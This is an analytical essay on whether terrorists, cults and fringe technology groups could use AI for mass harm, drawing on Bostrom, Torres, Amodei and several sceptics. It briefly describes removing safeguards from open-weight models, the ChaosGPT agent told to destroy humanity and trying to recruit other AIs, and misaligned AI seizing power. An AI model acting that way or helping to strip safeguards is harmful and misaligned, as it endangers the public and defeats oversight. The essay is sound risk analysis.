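# Terrorists, cults and dangerous AI: what rogue groups could do and how societies respond

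## What counts as a rogue group and as a dangerous AI system

Researchers in AI safety and counter-terrorism study whether a terrorist organisation, an apocalyptic cult or another fringe group could use, obtain or build an AI system capable of mass harm, and what a society should do about groups that might try. A rogue group here means a non-state group, from a small cell to an organisation of thousands, that is ready to cause mass harm or ignores the rules against it. The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

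The literature on the malicious use of AI is much more recent than that attack. *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), an early overview by two United Nations bodies, UNICRI for crime research and UNCCT for counter-terrorism, described this research as "still in its infancy". *Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024) divides work on the subject into theoretical research on how terrorists might use AI, given their ideologies and goals, and more recent experiments that test whether AI tools will produce harmful material.

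### The groups

Cook and colleagues define terrorism as unlawful violence, or the threat of it, outside regular warfare and typically against civilians, in pursuit of political, religious or other objectives. Their definition also requires that the attack be meant to frighten people beyond its victims and send them a message. Most terrorist organisations fit this definition well. They want to win supporters and coerce enemies, and killing everyone would not help them do either.

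Definitions of terrorism that require a message to an audience are hard to apply to omnicidal groups, which aim to kill all or nearly all human beings. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) point out in *Existential Terrorism* that nobody would be left to hear the message. They suggest, half seriously, that the attacker might be addressing God, nature or an alien race. They then count any extremist violence by a non-state actor as terrorism, even where "mass murder" would be the stricter name. That is surely the right choice for this subject, since an omnicidal group is no less dangerous if it falls outside a narrower definition.

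Kallenborn and Ackerman also count lone attackers. They reason that among eight billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly want to end the world, but one person would find this much harder than a group would. A group must share the motive, which in practice requires an ideology, and few ideologies have extinction as a goal. The people most likely to want extinction are therefore the least able to cause it. AI could change this. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, observe that AI lets a person get something like a human helper's flexible guidance while keeping the secrecy of working alone.

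"Cult" is the most disputed of the labels. It comes from the Latin *cultus*, meaning worship, and Harvey's *Abuse in New Religious Movements* traces its hostile sense to nineteenth-century Protestant attacks on Mormons, Spiritualists and others. The wider public adopted that sense in the 1960s, when young people in the West began joining new spiritual movements. By the 1980s scholars had split into two camps. Cultic-studies scholars, many of them psychologists and counsellors, relied on the testimony of former members and looked for techniques of control, such as unquestioning commitment to a leader and the cutting of family ties. Their opponents, mostly sociologists and scholars of religion, replied that the ex-members who speak out are not typical, that large numbers of people leave these movements voluntarily, and that the same behaviour occurs in established churches. They prefer the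 term "new religious movement". One definition that Harvey cites requires a first generation of converts, a leader with charismatic authority, and beliefs and practices outside the mainstream, but does not require harm.

Harvey writes that critics of the label "cult" believe it has sometimes legitimised excessive state action, as in the 1993 siege of the Branch Davidians, a religious community at Waco, Texas. In *Don't call it a cult*, ReligionLink's guide for journalists, the religion scholar Megan Goodwin warns that the label often marks communities as "legitimate targets of state surveillance and violence". Cultic-studies scholars, by contrast, value the word because it is negative, and some would also apply it to street gangs and terrorist organisations. In *The C Word*, Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024) reject it as a scholarly category because people can mean different things by it, but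 accept that survivors of abuse may find it useful for describing what happened to them.

The label "cult" is a poor predictor of mass violence. There are tens of thousands of new religious movements worldwide, and most have only a few members. Even belief in a coming apocalypse is a weak predictor. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that the danger comes from believers who think they themselves must bring the end about, while the rest are generally content to prepare and wait. From here on, "cult" means a closed group under a dominating leader, whatever it believes.

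Fringe technology groups work on a controversial technology outside established institutions, usually without violent aims. Examples include amateurs who edit genes in a home laboratory and hobbyists who retrain downloaded AI models. Such a group becomes a rogue group only if it disregards the rules against mass harm. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, wrote that a dangerous technology needs an agent to realise its potential, one who acts "through error or terror". The worry with fringe technology groups is mostly error, so measures designed against terror may not suit them.

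### How a frontier model comes about, and who can get at it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about biology and plan a holiday. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, developers start building a frontier model with a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number, and these numbers are the model's weights.

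In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. "Computing power", or "compute", refers to those chips and to the number of calculations they can perform. The need for it helps to explain why a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training, which comes next, takes less compute but a great deal of human labour. For instance, people rate the model's answers, and developers use the ratings to reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. This stage includes training the model to refuse harmful requests. Finally, developers build the model into a product with an interface, filters and perhaps access to the web. If they add software that lets the model plan and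 use tools over many steps with little human help, the result is an AI agent.

Training uses all that money and electricity to produce a file of numbers. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it.

Developers therefore have to decide how much access to give. Some models never leave the company. Others are available to customers through an app, or through a programming interface that lets a customer's own software send requests. In all these cases the model runs on machines that the company controls or supervises, so the company can screen and record requests, close accounts, and fix a fault for every user at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them privately, and the company has none of these powers. It also cannot undo the release, because although hosting sites can take the file down, which deters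 casual misusers, they cannot remove the copies people have already made.

Open release also has benefits. It lets people with little money adapt a model to a minority language or keep sensitive data on their own machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists decentralising power and supporting safety research among its advantages, but also notes that advanced open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months.

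Safeguards are measures developers use to try to stop a model from helping to cause harm. Developers layer several because each one sometimes fails. Some lose much more of their effect than others once an outsider has the model's weights.

| Safeguard | What it does | When an outsider holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Keeps dangerous material out of what the model learns | Lasts best, but filters miss things and can remove useful knowledge |
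| Training to refuse | Makes the model decline harmful requests | Further training can undo it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Block dangerous text on its way in or out | The holder can disable them |
| Monitoring and account bans | Detect suspicious users and shut them out | Gone, since there is no account |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removing harmful examples before training can be ten times as effective against later tampering as adding defences after training. Even on a company's own servers, the protection is incomplete. Evidence up to December 2025 showed that attempts to get past safeguards were succeeding less often than before, but still at a relatively high rate.

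### Three ways for AI to enter

In the simplest case, a member of a rogue group opens an account and asks an ordinary AI model for a translation, a recruiting text or help with a plan. UNICRI and UNCCT distinguish using a technology for its intended purpose, as when a terrorist chats with associates on a messaging app, from misusing it against the provider's terms, as when a terrorist incites violence on a social network. "Malicious use" covers both and depends on the user's intent. Much of the help that a group might want from AI looks innocent, so a filter that checks only the request has little evidence of that intent.

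A group might instead obtain a model without safeguards, either by removing the safeguards from an open-weight model or by stealing the weights of a closed one. The model remains a tool, but it no longer refuses requests, and no company monitors how it is used. The group must still find the materials, money and skilled people its plan requires.

In the remaining case, the AI system is itself the danger, because someone has told it to do harm or because nobody can control it. Cook and colleagues call this AI as an "uncontrolled weapon" and treat it separately from terrorists' use of AI as a tool. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) explains how these two dangers differ. An AI system is aligned, in the narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A very powerful aligned system could be misused, because it would do what a malicious owner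 wanted. A misaligned system has goals that its makers did not intend, and it might seize power from everyone, including its owner, because power is useful for almost any goal. Both scenarios concern future AI that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that a deliberate plan needs an AI that is at least fairly well aligned, because nobody can set up a dictatorship with a system that ignores instructions. If so, a terrorist organisation with a political programme has the same reason as everybody else to fear an uncontrollable AI, though an omnicidal group might not mind. A fringe technology group could release such a system with no wish to hurt anyone, which is error in Torres's sense. When an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, the outcome is usually called loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report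 2026*, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously.

### A formula for the risk

Kempkey and colleagues analyse catastrophic terrorism with a formula that is standard in risk assessment:

**expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity**

The attempt rate is how often non-state actors try to carry out a catastrophic attack. The success rate is the probability that an attempt works, and severity is how much harm a successful attempt causes.

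To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that groups attempt such an attack once every five years, that one attempt in twenty succeeds, and that a success kills 2,000 people. The expected harm is 0.2 × 0.05 × 2,000, or 20 deaths a year, although in nearly every year nobody dies. If AI doubled both the attempt rate and the success rate, the expected harm would be 80 deaths a year. If instead the attempt rate stayed the same but attackers tried to kill a billion people, with a success rate of one in 100,000, the expected harm would be 2,000 deaths a year, a hundred times the original figure. Much of the disagreement about small groups is over whether that one in 100,000 is too high, too low or really zero, and no one has a record of past cases from which to measure it.

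The formula's factors are not independent, since an easier attack will probably tempt more people to try. Kempkey and colleagues use the formula only to judge whether a factor is likely to rise, not by how much. They do not apply it to loss of control because they think the mechanisms are too speculative and any numbers would give false precision.

Separating the attempt rate, the success rate and severity helps to locate the disagreements. Disagreements about who wants mass destruction concern the attempt rate. What a small group can obtain affects the success rate, and also severity if a better model makes a worse attack possible. Another dispute is about uplift, which is how much AI increases a person's ability to do harm. Uplift mainly affects the success rate, where sceptics stress tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not convey.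 But uplift could also raise the attempt rate by encouraging people who would otherwise have given up.

Public hostility to a technology also affects the attempt rate, as does the choice between suppression (banning, prosecuting, dissolving or closely surveilling a group) and engagement (regular contact, with advice, shared norms or support). People disagree even about whether suppression raises or lowers the rate, because a raid may stop one plot and provoke another. Suppression also harms group members who were never going to attack anyone, and the formula does not include that harm.

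There are three main views of the danger from rogue groups. The first is that as powerful tools spread, some small group or single person will eventually cause a catastrophe. The astronomer Martin Rees, quoted by Kallenborn and Ackerman, expressed this fear with the image of millions of fingers on the button of a doomsday machine. The second view, held by sceptics including Kallenborn and Ackerman, is that terrorists' ambition has always far exceeded their ability and that the chance of their ending humanity is "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. The third is that surveillance, bans and raids against strange or unpopular groups would do more harm than the groups themselves.

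## The case that small groups will be able to cause catastrophe

People who expect a small group to cause a catastrophe usually base their argument on where technology is heading. For most of the twentieth century only a state could kill on a vast scale, because nuclear weapons needed rare materials, and chemical and biological programmes tended to be large. About 25 years ago the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, and he feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the same worry into a general argument about invention. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, used Joy's phrase as a heading for his own fears about AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

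### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than care, and it has no way to undo an invention.

Bostrom uses the history of the atomic bomb to show what he means by luck. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough.

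In this "easy nukes" story, Szilard tries to keep the secret, but other physicists are bound to have the same idea, and he can persuade them to keep quiet only by telling them what to hide. If the US government then bans nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists try to guess the reason, and some guess correctly. After a few cities are destroyed, governments become willing to confiscate glass and batteries, but there is too much of both to collect. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people live without electricity or glass, under constant police raids. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build another. The real world avoided this only because physics makes nuclear weapons hard to build.

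Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people (1.2 billion out of eight billion) or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is, and Bostrom defines it by three features:

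- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that over 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

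Bostrom calls these few people the "apocalyptic residual". They need not want to kill everyone, because if each can destroy one city, many separate attacks may together bring down civilisation. Bostrom expects the attackers to include extortionists, people seeking revenge, people with delusions and people who want to see what would happen. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million fits this description, which in a world of eight billion is more than 8,000 people. If only a tenth of them succeeded, they would destroy more than 800 cities.

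The number of attackers matters less as weapons become more destructive. Bostrom imagines a nuclear device that five semi-skilled people could build in a year, and thinks most cities would probably survive its invention. But if the same team could spend that year making a biological agent that kills billions, he expects civilisation would last only a few years, because a single team would be enough to destroy it. He points out that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

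Nobody can see into the urn, and centuries of harmless draws are some evidence that it holds no black ball. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, and claims only that it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be confident that it is false. I think that modest claim is hard to reject, but it gives no estimate of the danger. The hypothesis could be true even if small groups never became dangerous, because it also covers inventions that give states a reason to strike first, reward millions of people for small harms, or cause disaster by accident.

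Critics also object that technology spreads protection as well as weapons. Vaccines, protective equipment and medicines might reach everyone as quickly as the means of attack. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability closes once people can afford a defence against it, but he replies that the defence may come too late, or never, as may be the case with nuclear explosions.

### Four remedies

If the hypothesis is true, Bostrom sees four ways to make the world safe. The first is to restrict technological development. Stopping it everywhere is unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Governments and funders could still slow the most dangerous lines of research and speed up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. This requires people to know something about a technology before they develop it, so Bostrom gives the balls in his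 metaphor different textures, which hint at their colours. He expects the policy to delay the problem but not solve it where attack stays easier than defence.

The second remedy is to change people's motives so that fewer want destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%. The effect is small because so little is known about how many attackers the weapon would require. Suppose that 8,000 people are willing to attack, and that the number needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one upwards, with 1 to 10 as likely as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000. Cutting the number of willing attackers to 4,000 helps only if between 4,000 and 8,000 are needed, which is true in about 8% of the cases in which 8,000 would have been enough.

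Bostrom's third remedy is preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. He turns to it because censorship cannot stop other people from rediscovering an idea, controls on materials fail when the materials are widely available, and the threat of punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die. He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software screens the recordings as they come in, and officers look at whatever seems suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about US$140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output.

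The fourth remedy is effective global governance. If one misuse of a biological invention could kill billions, a single country that refused to police its citizens would endanger everyone else. Global governance would also have to restrain states, which domestic policing cannot do.

Bostrom argues that governments might be too late if they wait for a clear danger before building a surveillance system on that scale. Building it would take many years, while there might be only days of warning, for instance if a blogger noticed a destructive use for a newly published laboratory result. He suggests that a state could build the system early and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would make oppression easier, and proposes a design in which several independent parties must consent before anyone can use it.

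Bostrom offers the hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, but he does not say that the world should build the Panopticon. He leaves others to weigh the reasons against these measures, and would start with narrower steps, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories. The objections to mass surveillance are serious enough to support a rival view of the whole subject, and someone who fully accepts the urn argument could still think such surveillance worse than the risk it is meant to reduce.

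### The doomsday-button sum

Bostrom relies on large numbers of people without doing much arithmetic. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, supplies a sum. Imagine a world of ten billion people in which 500 have a button that would cause total destruction. None of them wants to press it, but each has a 1% chance per decade of doing so by accident. Each person therefore gets through the decade safely with probability 0.99, and if the accidents are independent, all 500 do so with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times:

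**chance of catastrophe = 1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993**

Torres concludes that doom within a decade would be almost certain even if only 0.000005% of the population had a button that would cause it. Other inputs give very different results.

| People with a button | Chance that each presses it, per decade | Chance of catastrophe, per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 500 | 0.01% | 5% |
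| 50 | 1% | 39% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% |

The expected number of presses in a decade is the number of people multiplied by the chance that each presses the button. Torres's figures give five expected presses, so it would be surprising if there were none. If each person's chance were 0.01% instead of 1%, the expected number would be 0.05, and the catastrophe would be unlikely. Torres chose the 1% for illustration, and nobody has the data to replace it with a better estimate.

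The calculation also assumes that accidents are independent. If all 500 people relied on the same safety mechanism, and the only danger was a 1% chance of it failing, the risk would be 1% rather than 99%. But the result depends most on the assumption that there is a button that one person can operate, that always succeeds and that nobody can counteract. If only one press in a hundred led to a catastrophe, each person's chance of causing one would fall from 1% to 0.01%, and the total risk would fall to 5%. Most of the disagreement about real technologies is over whether anything like the button will ever exist.

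A defender of the argument can reply that small risks add up. A 5% risk per decade comes to about 40% over a century, and any fixed risk approaches certainty if it lasts long enough. But the risk need not stay fixed. If people learned from near misses and halved the risk every decade, the total over all future time would stay below 10%. The calculation is best read as a reason not to hand out such buttons faster than people learn to make them safe.

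Torres used this arithmetic to argue that error could become a greater threat than terrorism. It also applies to deliberate attacks, but each person's chance of causing one depends on motive. Torres illustrates this by comparing a world of peaceful people, nearly all of whom have access to weapons that could end it, with a world of psychopaths, a quarter of whom have access to a single such weapon. The first world is safer, at least from deliberate attack. Torres also holds that most terrorists would never use such a weapon, because their aims are political.

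### From inventions in general to AI

Surveys of catastrophic AI risk usually treat malicious use as a separate category, and their argument resembles Bostrom's. Only a few specialists now know how to cause a catastrophe. An AI assistant could give many more people that skill, and the danger grows with their number. Reckless developers add to the danger. If twenty laboratories could release a hazardous model, the least cautious one effectively decides whether it is released, even if the other nineteen would have held it back. Bostrom calls this effect the "unilateralist's curse" and discusses it in connection with publishing nuclear secrets.

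These surveys also cover AI as the weapon itself. In 2023, a month after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, someone used it to build an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. The agent gathered material about nuclear weapons, tried to recruit other AI systems and posted on Twitter, all without effect. GPT-4 was far weaker than current models, so the episode is little evidence of what such agents can do now. But it suggests that when a tool is free and people have nothing to lose by trying, someone will try, if only as a stunt.

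Pistono and Yampolskiy had already asked, in *Unethical Research* (2016), who might make a harmful AI on purpose. They noted that hundreds of papers discussed how to make AI safe, but they knew of none on how someone might design a malevolent one. They followed the practice in computer security, where researchers publish weaknesses so that others can repair them, but withheld any detail that would be useful to an attacker and hard to counter. Their list of possible makers includes doomsday cults, criminals, psychopaths who want a place in history, people seeking suicide by AI, and people who take no care because they deny that AI is risky.

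In *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*, an article for general readers, Yampolskiy explains why he ranks deliberate design as the most dangerous case. A malicious maker's system can have every fault of a well-meant one, as well as a harmful purpose. This is a reasonable argument about severity, but it has little to do with small groups in particular. The article's list of makers begins with militaries, governments and corporations, which have far more money and expertise than any cult.

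Pistono and Yampolskiy argue that a cult unable to build an advanced AI might not need to, because open-source code could let people without much technical skill turn a safe product into a malevolent one. They do not conclude that code should stay secret, because secrecy would let a malicious project escape scrutiny, and historically more people have repaired software than attacked it. They say they do not know how to resolve this dilemma.

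### Ability and motive

The malicious-use argument is incomplete, because giving a skill to a thousand times as many people does not multiply the danger by a thousand if hardly any of them want to use it to do harm. Amodei tries to complete the argument with a claim about what sort of people have had the skill until now.

A person able to start a plague, he reasons, probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, self-discipline and a promising career to lose. Such people seldom want to kill strangers, and the violent loners who do usually lack the training and patience. Ability and motive may therefore be negatively correlated, which would have protected everyone by accident. One exception was Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs through the post and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years.

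Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation by giving violent loners an expert's ability. He imagines a model that would not only supply facts but also guide an average person through a long process over weeks or months, sorting out problems as they arose, much as technical support helps a customer with a faulty computer.

The correlation between ability and intent greatly affects the expected number of people who have both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30,000 people are able to cause a catastrophe and one in ten million of them wants to. The expected number who are both able and willing is 0.003. Now suppose AI extends the ability to 30 million people from the general population, of whom one in a million wants to use it. The expected number becomes 30. A thousandfold increase in able people has produced a ten-thousandfold increase in people who are both able and willing, because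 the newcomers are less carefully selected than the experts were.

Sceptics first told Amodei that search engines already offered the same information. When models improved, they objected that theoretical knowledge would not be enough to complete the whole process. He replies that search engines never supplied the practical know-how, and that Anthropic's measurements by mid-2025 suggested models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. Independent trials matter because Anthropic sells these models and made the measurements itself.

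Amodei thinks the best objection is that very few people may ever have both the motive and the ability to cause a catastrophe. Violent loners are often erratic, and most may not have the patience for months of work, even with an AI to guide them. A biological attack might also infect the attacker, its victims are hard to choose, and it would not satisfy someone with military fantasies.

Amodei accepts that this may be true, and would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he thinks it is flimsy protection, because motives change and ideological terrorists have shown more patience than loners, as in the long preparation for the attacks of 11 September 2001. He sees a serious risk that, over several years and among millions of people, someone will carry out an attack with casualties in the millions or more. His reply is a persuasive reason for precautions,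 but it does not establish how likely an attack is. That depends on how many people would persist through failure, which he does not estimate.

Amodei proposes different precautions from Bostrom's. He wants AI companies to block dangerous requests, governments to require openness from those companies and perhaps more later, and public health systems to prepare better defences. Most of the controls would apply to a few companies rather than to everyone's private life. This approach works only while those companies control the models an attacker would want.

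### Which part of the risk would rise

In August 2026, Kempkey and colleagues published a more cautious assessment of whether small wars, civil wars and insurgencies make catastrophic terrorism more dangerous as AI advances. They judged the effects on attempt rate, success rate and severity separately. They considered three routes: fighters bring skills home from war zones, AI helps plan attacks, and AI helps separate groups work together. The table gives their ratings for a future with more capable AI.

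| Route | Rise in attempt rate | Rise in success rate | Rise in severity | Confidence in the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI-assisted planning | Likely or probable | Likely or probable | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI-enabled coordination | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

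The wording follows a scale in the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*. "Highly likely" means a probability of about 80% to 90%, "likely or probable" about 55% to 75%, "realistic possibility" 40% to just under 50%, and "unlikely" about 25% to 35%.

Kempkey and colleagues are thus most confident about the success rate. People in war zones gain tacit knowledge that a downloaded model does not supply, such as how to keep equipment working while an enemy tries to stop it. They give the example of Latin American drug cartel members, who reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. But cartel drone attacks in Mexico had already risen from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, so the reported training cannot explain that growth. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the skills passed on so far have been human ones, with no sign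 yet of AI capabilities spreading the same way.

They also expect AI-assisted planning to make attempts more frequent, because it would guide people who have no organisation behind them. They have a plausible mechanism for how AI could help with coordination, but almost no evidence. Iran took four decades to build its network of allied armed groups. AI might shorten such work, but nobody has yet observed it doing so.

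These ratings of "highly likely" would be correct even if AI raised the success rate only from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000, which would increase expected harm by just a tenth. Kempkey and colleagues also assume in every rating that capable AI systems reach non-state groups, and they do not forecast when this will happen.

The case for catastrophe depends most on attacks becoming more severe, and this is the claim with the weakest support. Kempkey and colleagues rate a rise in severity as unlikely in the near term on all three routes. Fighters are bringing home conventional skills rather than AI capabilities. Someone who plans an attack with AI must still obtain materials, build something that works and use it without being caught. Groups that cooperate only through occasional exchanges are not integrated enough to combine their abilities in one attack. Even for the future, Kempkey and colleagues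 put the probability below one half, but they say this may be too low for biological attacks, where recent research has found greater risks from AI than earlier studies did.

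## The case that terrorists and cults will remain too weak

Sceptics can accept that AI will make some attackers more capable, but they doubt that it will enable a terrorist cell or a cult to cause a global catastrophe, because so much else has to go right for the attackers. Kallenborn and Ackerman, who set out this position most fully, ask how a non-state group or one person could cause human extinction or the worldwide collapse of civilisation, which is far harder than mass murder. They write that a nuclear bomb in New York would be a disaster for the city but would not threaten humanity unless it set off a long chain of further events.

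### Three pathways

The most obvious pathway is an attack that kills nearly everyone. A few people cannot do this on their own, so they need either a weapon that spreads by itself or control of someone else's weapons. Kallenborn and Ackerman think engineered microorganisms are the only existing weapons with this potential that terrorists could plausibly make. Experts disagree about how plausible that is. Some point to technical obstacles that have persisted for years, while a study by the US National Academies concluded that scientists could overcome most and perhaps all of them in time.

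Terrorists could not plausibly collect enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity, so they would have to provoke a war between nuclear states. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this an indirect attack. It works only if leaders react in particular ways at a moment of high tension, and the attackers do not control how leaders react or when tensions are high.

The second pathway is to sabotage a protective measure. Suppose a large asteroid is heading for Earth and NASA prepares a mission to deflect it. A terrorist sympathiser on the staff delays the launch, and humanity dies even though the terrorists never attacked anyone. Such sabotage may take only modest skill, but it has to coincide with an imminent danger. Terrorists who disrupt a climate summit achieve little, because the leaders can meet again a few weeks later.

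The third pathway, systemic harm, could lead to the end of the world without anyone wanting it. After a large attack with a biological weapon, governments might restrict biological research so heavily that scientists could not stop a worse pandemic later. They might devote so much money and attention to terrorism that they neglect other dangers. Or they might overreact, for instance by removing the safeguards from a very powerful AI system to hunt down the attackers faster.

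| Pathway | Wish to end the world | Ability needed | Dependence on circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Needed | Extraordinary | Lowest of the four |
| Provoking states to attack | Needed | High, including a grasp of how governments behave | High |
| Sabotage of protection | Usually needed | Often modest | Very high |
| Systemic harm | Not needed | Anything from low to high | High, above all for crude attacks |

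Ability and luck can partly replace each other. A crude assassination might start a war between great powers, but almost no assassinations do. An attacker who wants to depend less on luck needs much more skill. Kallenborn and Ackerman therefore find no pathway open to a group with ordinary abilities and ordinary luck.

### A superintelligence in terrorist hands

Kallenborn and Ackerman treat artificial superintelligence, an AI better than humans at every intellectual task, as a speculative weapon for a direct attack. A superintelligence under terrorist control might take over society or exterminate humanity. Even one with a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, might do so if people stood in its way.

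Whether terrorists could get a superintelligence depends on what it takes to build one. If it takes a huge data centre and exceptional programmers, few groups have any chance, although a radicalised employee with access to the data centre might. If a laptop and a connection to rented computers are enough, the danger is much greater. Safety standards would not help much in either case, since terrorists can ignore them. Kallenborn and Ackerman put the immediate risk at zero because nobody had built a superintelligence. They expect the risk to jump once somebody does, and to grow as the knowledge spreads, though governments would also respond with controls.

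They call the overall risk "extremely low" for the near to medium term because a direct attack would take expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, even one with a state sponsor, and the other pathways need rare circumstances. They do not rule it out, because each pathway is possible in theory and advances in technology, including AI, might lower the barriers considerably. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it concerns extinction and collapse. A group could kill a million people without coming near either, so the judgement is less reassuring about the catastrophes that worry Amodei.

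### Few groups want it, and fewer could organise it

Kallenborn and Ackerman assume that reasons other than ideology for joining a terrorist group, such as family duty, romance and the search for thrills, would rarely lead someone to accept the destruction of the world. They identify three ideologies that plausibly could. The first is the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can follow, though many who hold it expect a chosen few to survive and so have a reason to avoid any weapon that would leave the Earth uninhabitable. The second is a form of environmentalism that regards humanity as a disease of the planet. The third is strong negative utilitarianism, the view that morality consists of reducing suffering, which might seem to justify ending all life. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted this third view.

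Most terrorists also have people they claim to fight for. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Byman and Subrahmanian (2026) observe that even the Islamic State has constituents and would not want to harm large numbers of them. A spreading disease would infect supporters as well as enemies. They make an exception for cults and nihilistic individuals, who have no constituents to lose. Aum Shinrikyo was such a cult, but its weapons programmes mostly failed even though it had trained scientists.

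The scientists' difficulties illustrate the argument from tacit knowledge. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, argues that threat assessments overrate written knowledge. It says they underrate the need for practical skill, for combining separate stages of development into one process, and for the lasting organisation of people and equipment this requires. Secrecy makes all of this harder. Recruiting more specialists adds skill, but each newcomer might talk to the police, while a small group has fewer people who can notice a mistake.

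Byman and Subrahmanian apply a similar argument to attacks in general. Untrained people often fail because of stress, inexperience and bad logistics, and AI does not supply the trust, money and experience that an advanced operation needs. They therefore expect "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" rather than a large rise in the number of sophisticated attacks.

History gives some support to this forecast. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, find that terrorists have adopted new communication technologies early, from newspapers to social media, but prefer attack methods that are cheap, simple and easily available. In 2003 the fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq. In 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist cyber-attacks, but by May 2026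 nobody had confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organisation, while terrorists had killed people with knives and vehicles. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, also criticise the habit of portraying extremists as quick and skilled adopters of anything new.

This record is too short to be strong evidence on its own. Even if the chance of a destructive terrorist cyber-attack had been 5% a year since 2009, there would be about a 40% chance of seeing none in seventeen years.

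### Does terrorism work?

Some sceptics go further and doubt that most terrorists are seriously trying to achieve their stated aims. The essayist Gwern collects the evidence in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*. The political scientist Max Abrahms studied 28 well-known campaigns and found that none achieved its policy goals by attacking civilians. Another study found that 4% of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006 obtained their strategic demands. Terrorist groups also reject generous compromises, fight rivals with the same programme, and carry on after governments have resolved their grievances. Gwern concludes that people join mainly for friendship and belonging.

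In *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, Gwern writes that groups with years of preparation often kill fewer people than a single untrained murderer does. They favour elaborate, exciting plots over dull methods that would do more harm. Gwern argues that they would have become better at killing long ago if it were their main purpose.

These findings apply more to the average terrorist than to an omnicidal one. If a group wants no concessions from any government, counting the policy goals it achieved would not measure its success. Gwern's theory also does not fit well with the claim that terrorists lack ability. If they already leave effective methods unused, lack of ability is not what holds them back, and some extra help from AI may change little. Kallenborn and Ackerman are describing the rare groups whose ambition exceeds their ability, so both accounts can be true of different people.

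Intuitions differ widely in *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, an online forum debate. The opening post assumes that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, would improve very suddenly. It gives a probability of 0.5 each to some malicious person existing, such a person obtaining the code, and that person using it to seize the world, for a combined probability of one in eight.

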